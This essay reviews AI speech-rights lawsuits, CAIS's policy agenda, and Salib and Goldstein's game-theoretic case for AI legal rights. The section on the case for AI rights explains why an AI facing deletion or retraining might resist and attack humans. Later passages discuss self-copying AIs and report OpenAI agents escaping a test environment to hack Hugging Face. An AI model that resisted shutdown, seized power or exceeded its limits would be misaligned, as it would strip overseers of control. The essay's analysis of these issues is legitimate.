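US courts had not definitively answered this question by July 2026 (Navaroli, *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, 2026). The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and she sued the company behind it. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, comparing its chatbots to characters in video games (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025).

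On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her as writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" were speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that they were. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the output, as Branum notes.

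Conway's ruling supported Salib on whether chatbots produce speech, but it did not reject his critics' best argument, the one about listeners. It was a provisional decision by one trial judge. The free speech group FIRE urged a higher court to take up the question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the parties settled in January 2026 and no appeals court ruled on it. Lyons thinks Garcia's claims should have faced strict scrutiny and would probably have failed, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said.

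A 2026 case in Minnesota also left the question unsettled, although the state won an early ruling. Minnesota had banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of real people, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted speech based on content. The US Justice Department took xAI's side, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. His main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

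Lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are closer to the subject of SB 1047 because they concern help with violence. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the attack says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it and that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI. Among its other defences, OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge who accepted those arguments would not need to decide whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.

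## How Salib's proposals compare with CAIS's agenda

Salib's free-speech articles defended the kind of rules for AI developers that CAIS sought through SB 1047. Since then, he has worked mainly on legal rights for AI systems themselves. He thinks advanced systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, and that this would make people safer. CAIS's annual reviews and recent announcements contain no such proposal.

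### What CAIS has asked governments to do

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public 34 questions about how to hold the relevant people and companies accountable for AI, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). CAIS replied with a proposed regulatory framework, which it mentioned in its review of the year but did not describe. In the same review, CAIS explained its general approach, which was to seek both research and regulation quickly because it thought neither would be enough alone.

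The Action Fund's federal work in 2024 focused mostly on funding for technical agencies. The Fund organised a letter in which more than 80 technology organisations asked Congress to fully fund AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also arranged a letter from members of Congress in both parties requesting $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. The Center for AI Safety (2024) counted the $10 million as a success for the Fund. Advocacy groups tend to overstate their own influence, and Congress might have provided the money anyway, but the Fund clearly wanted the government to be able to test models itself. In August 2024 CAIS also held a workshop on securing and governing AI chips, where 14 of the 20 participants were professors who specialised in hardware security.

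CAIS planned to publish measurements of AI models' capabilities and safety in 2025, and it hoped to work with the incoming Trump administration. In March 2025, Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI proposed that rival states deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects. By June 2026 CAIS had launched the Frontier Security Institute, which focuses on national security. It had also hired a new head of public engagement to take its research to people outside the technical community. In announcing the hire, CAIS mentioned the institute but did not set out the institute's policies (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

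### The case for AI rights

In its policy work, CAIS tries to control AI through the people who build it, test it or supply its chips. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) asked what the law could do if that control failed. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, previously worked at CAIS, according to AI Frontiers' *Simon Goldstein*, and is still a CAIS research affiliate.

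Salib and Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that match or outperform people at most valuable work and can carry out long plans on their own. They assume that such a system would have goals that partly conflict with human goals, would anticipate what people might do, and might win a fight with them but couldn't be sure of it. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and can delete or retrain it at will. It has good reason to, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less than one that shares 80%. Deletion or retraining would keep the system from achieving its current goals, so it has a reason to resist. Since the police and the government would side with the company, the system also has a reason to disable them.

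Salib and Goldstein turned this into a game with two players, humans and AIs. For humans, "attacking" means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means permanently removing humans' power to interfere. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
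| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are arbitrary, but their order depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains a lot and that attacking is safer than waiting to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledged that other games might fit the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

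Threatening to punish AIs that attack would not deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing left to lose. A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would give it something to lose. If humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey, this right raises the AIs' payoff in the model to 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500. The AIs now prefer obeying to rebelling, which would get them 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone, which would get humans 3,000.

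This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs the 1,000 they need without ending up with less than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything it gives the AIs comes out of the humans' share, and the AIs would expect them to. And if humans treated the AIs more kindly, by no longer exploiting them and leaving them alone, the AIs would do best by attacking.

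Salib and Goldstein's solution is trade. A contract not to fight would be useless, since after a successful attack there might be no court to enforce it and nobody to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and contract law stops either side from taking what it was promised and giving nothing back. That is much less than 5,000, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earns, and the right to sue people who damage it, since otherwise people could get their way by threatening to do so.

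Salib and Goldstein's argument is clever, but their model supports a weaker conclusion than the one they sometimes draw. They wrote that contract rights make cooperation the "dominant strategy", meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. In the final version of their game, however, a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside mutual trade. Rights make peace rational only for a side that expects the other to keep it. A well-known law might help create that expectation, as Salib and Goldstein argued, but wouldn't guarantee it.

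The model also leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein said that including it would generally just require more exchanges before trade came out ahead. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth at least 0.06% less than the one before, the total never passes 5,000. With billions of exchanges, the discount from one to the next could well be smaller than that. But both sides would have to expect trade to continue indefinitely, because if they knew which exchange would be the last, they would have a reason to attack before it.

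Salib and Goldstein thought people and AIs could continue to trade even if AIs became better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour might need only half an hour to do her own tax return. She should still pay an accountant $300 to do it, since she could bill $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more.

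They conceded that the argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. The AI would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. This exception is large because energy is one of the two shortages they considered plausible. The argument also doesn't cover an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity without risk that needed nothing from people.

Their evidence that trade prevents violence comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism believable, but the people studied could not copy themselves or work without sleep, as AIs might, and few could have expected to do without the other side permanently.

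### Why today's models might still be dangerous

Salib and Goldstein presented the idea to general readers in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. CAIS had launched the magazine a month earlier, in April 2025, as a forum for expert commentary. CAIS gave the proposal a platform but didn't necessarily endorse it.

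The essay examined how well older arguments about AI risk apply to current models. In those arguments, which Nick Bostrom explored in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and nearly any goal would give it reasons to gather resources, deceive opponents and avoid shutdown. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips can never be certain it has counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into equipment for checking.

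Salib and Goldstein thought large language models were different. These models learn by imitating human writing, so their goals tend to look roughly human, and getting better at reasoning hadn't made them single-minded. Salib had also argued in 2024 that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful successor because, like its own developers now, it couldn't be sure that what it built would share its goals.

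Salib and Goldstein still saw two dangers. The first was that models could become less human in their behaviour, because developers now give many of them a second round of training that rewards correct answers to hard problems in subjects such as mathematics. Similar training produced AlphaZero, a game-playing system known for its strange but effective moves. The second was that even human-like AI might not be safe, since people also fight over scarce resources. Salib and Goldstein wanted legal, economic and cultural institutions that would make cooperation worthwhile for both humans and AI. They called this "cultural alignment" and proposed contract, property and litigation rights as the first step.

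Events in 2026 supported their worries more than their reassurance. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and about 700 of them took part in hacking the AI company Hugging Face. The agents pursued a task well past the limits OpenAI had set, though not to the extreme of the paperclip-maximizer thought experiment.

### Pausing AI and making a deal with China

Salib's other proposals from 2026 are closer to ordinary policy. In *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button*, also in AI Frontiers, he argued that a state takeover would do more harm than good. He thought narrower powers, such as taxation and a right to pause AI, could address problems ranging from inequality to catastrophic risk. He had already written a research article, *AI Nationalization*, which LawAI lists under August 2026.

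A government that can order a pause needs to know when to do so. The testing agencies that the Action Fund wanted Congress to pay for would help it decide, so the two proposals fit together well.

The pause button is harder to reconcile with Salib's work on AI rights. There is no conflict if it only stops companies from training new models, but if it also suspends running systems, it looks like the kind of attack that he and Goldstein thought an AI would strike first to prevent.

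Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest a way round this. Switching a system off while saving its weights and current state is reversible, so they compare it to quarantine or pretrial detention, which the law allows even for people with full human rights. They also think corporate-style legal status is compatible with an off-switch, because the state can dissolve any corporation it has created. This should reassure people who want to keep control, but it might worry the AI, which has to believe its rights will last before it has a reason to choose trade over attack. Salib and Goldstein would presumably reply that humans would lose too much trade by taking the rights away.

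The usual objection to a pause is that China would keep developing AI. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an October 2026 article on Salib's list of publications, addresses this objection. The US restricts China's access to advanced chips, and some safety advocates want to tighten those restrictions while also negotiating a joint slowdown. The article argues that these two aims conflict. If China expects to stay short of chips, its best hope of catching up is to find better algorithms, perhaps by using AI to do the research, so China would be foolish to accept limits on that research while remaining short of chips.

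The article therefore proposes that China agree to a ban on using AI to automate AI development, and that the US in return give it access to chips on equal terms. Until then the US should keep its restrictions so that it has something to offer. The precedent is the Cold War treaties that left the US and the Soviet Union with roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons.

The incentives make sense, but the nuclear comparison is weakest on verification. Countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but banned AI research might look much like any other work in a data centre. If China cheated, it would already have the chips. Research on chip security, the subject of CAIS's 2024 workshop, might eventually help if chips could transmit data on how their owners used them.

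Hendrycks had also drawn on the Cold War, but he emphasised deterrence, while Salib emphasised arms control. The two approaches could be compatible, since a threat of sabotage might push both countries towards a deal. Salib's argument still implies that relying on threats alone is risky, because a country that expects to be permanently inferior has less reason to show restraint.

### Where Salib and CAIS agree and differ

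Salib and CAIS agree about the danger and much of what governments should do now. Salib and Goldstein cite CAIS's statement on extinction risk as evidence of expert concern. They say that new laws holding people accountable for misusing AI "would be welcome", and their footnote gives SB 1047 as the first example. This is more favorable than Salib's 2024 article with Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, which took no position on whether the bill was good policy. Salib and Goldstein also think banning dangerous systems until alignment improves might be wise, if it were feasible.

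Salib's proposals differ from CAIS's agenda on what happens once AI systems can operate without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein expect that laws that work only through human developers will fail at that point. They want the law to deal with AI systems directly, first by giving them rights and later by imposing duties as well.

Some of CAIS's own research gives a reason to doubt this plan. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper CAIS listed among its work for 2023, predicted that competition would produce selfish AI systems that put their own spread ahead of human goals. If that is right, giving AIs property rights could make matters worse. An AI that earns money can rent more computers and run more copies of itself, so the systems most inclined to copy themselves might end up owning the most.

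Salib has a partial answer, since he has argued that AIs may have reasons not to copy or improve themselves. But his argument is about what a rational AI would choose, and if even a few AIs choose to copy themselves, they will soon outnumber those that don't.

CAIS did not direct that paper at Salib, and Hendrycks doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the proposal for AI rights. Some of the philosophers CAIS hosted in 2023 wrote about a related question, whether AI agents have moral status. Salib and Goldstein deliberately avoid that question. Their argument depends on AIs' observable behavior and would apply even if no AI ever felt anything.

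Alexander and Simon name four other prominent opponents of AI rights: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. All four worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Bengio signed CAIS's extinction statement and has praised its textbook, so CAIS would be disagreeing with an ally if it adopted Salib's view. A possible reply to all four, based on Salib and Goldstein's game, is that an AI facing deletion at any moment has the strongest reason to make itself hard to switch off.

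CAIS influenced the AI rights article. In it, Salib and Goldstein thank participants at a CAIS workshop for their help and draw on two pieces of CAIS research: a survey of AI deception that Goldstein wrote with Hendrycks and others, and a benchmark that tests whether AIs seek power in text-based games.

There is much less evidence that Salib's ideas have influenced CAIS. Its magazine published two of his essays, but the other similarities are only in subject matter. CAIS worked on chip security two years before he proposed a chip deal with China, and SB 1047, which would have let California ask a court to stop a dangerous release, came well before he wrote about a pause button.
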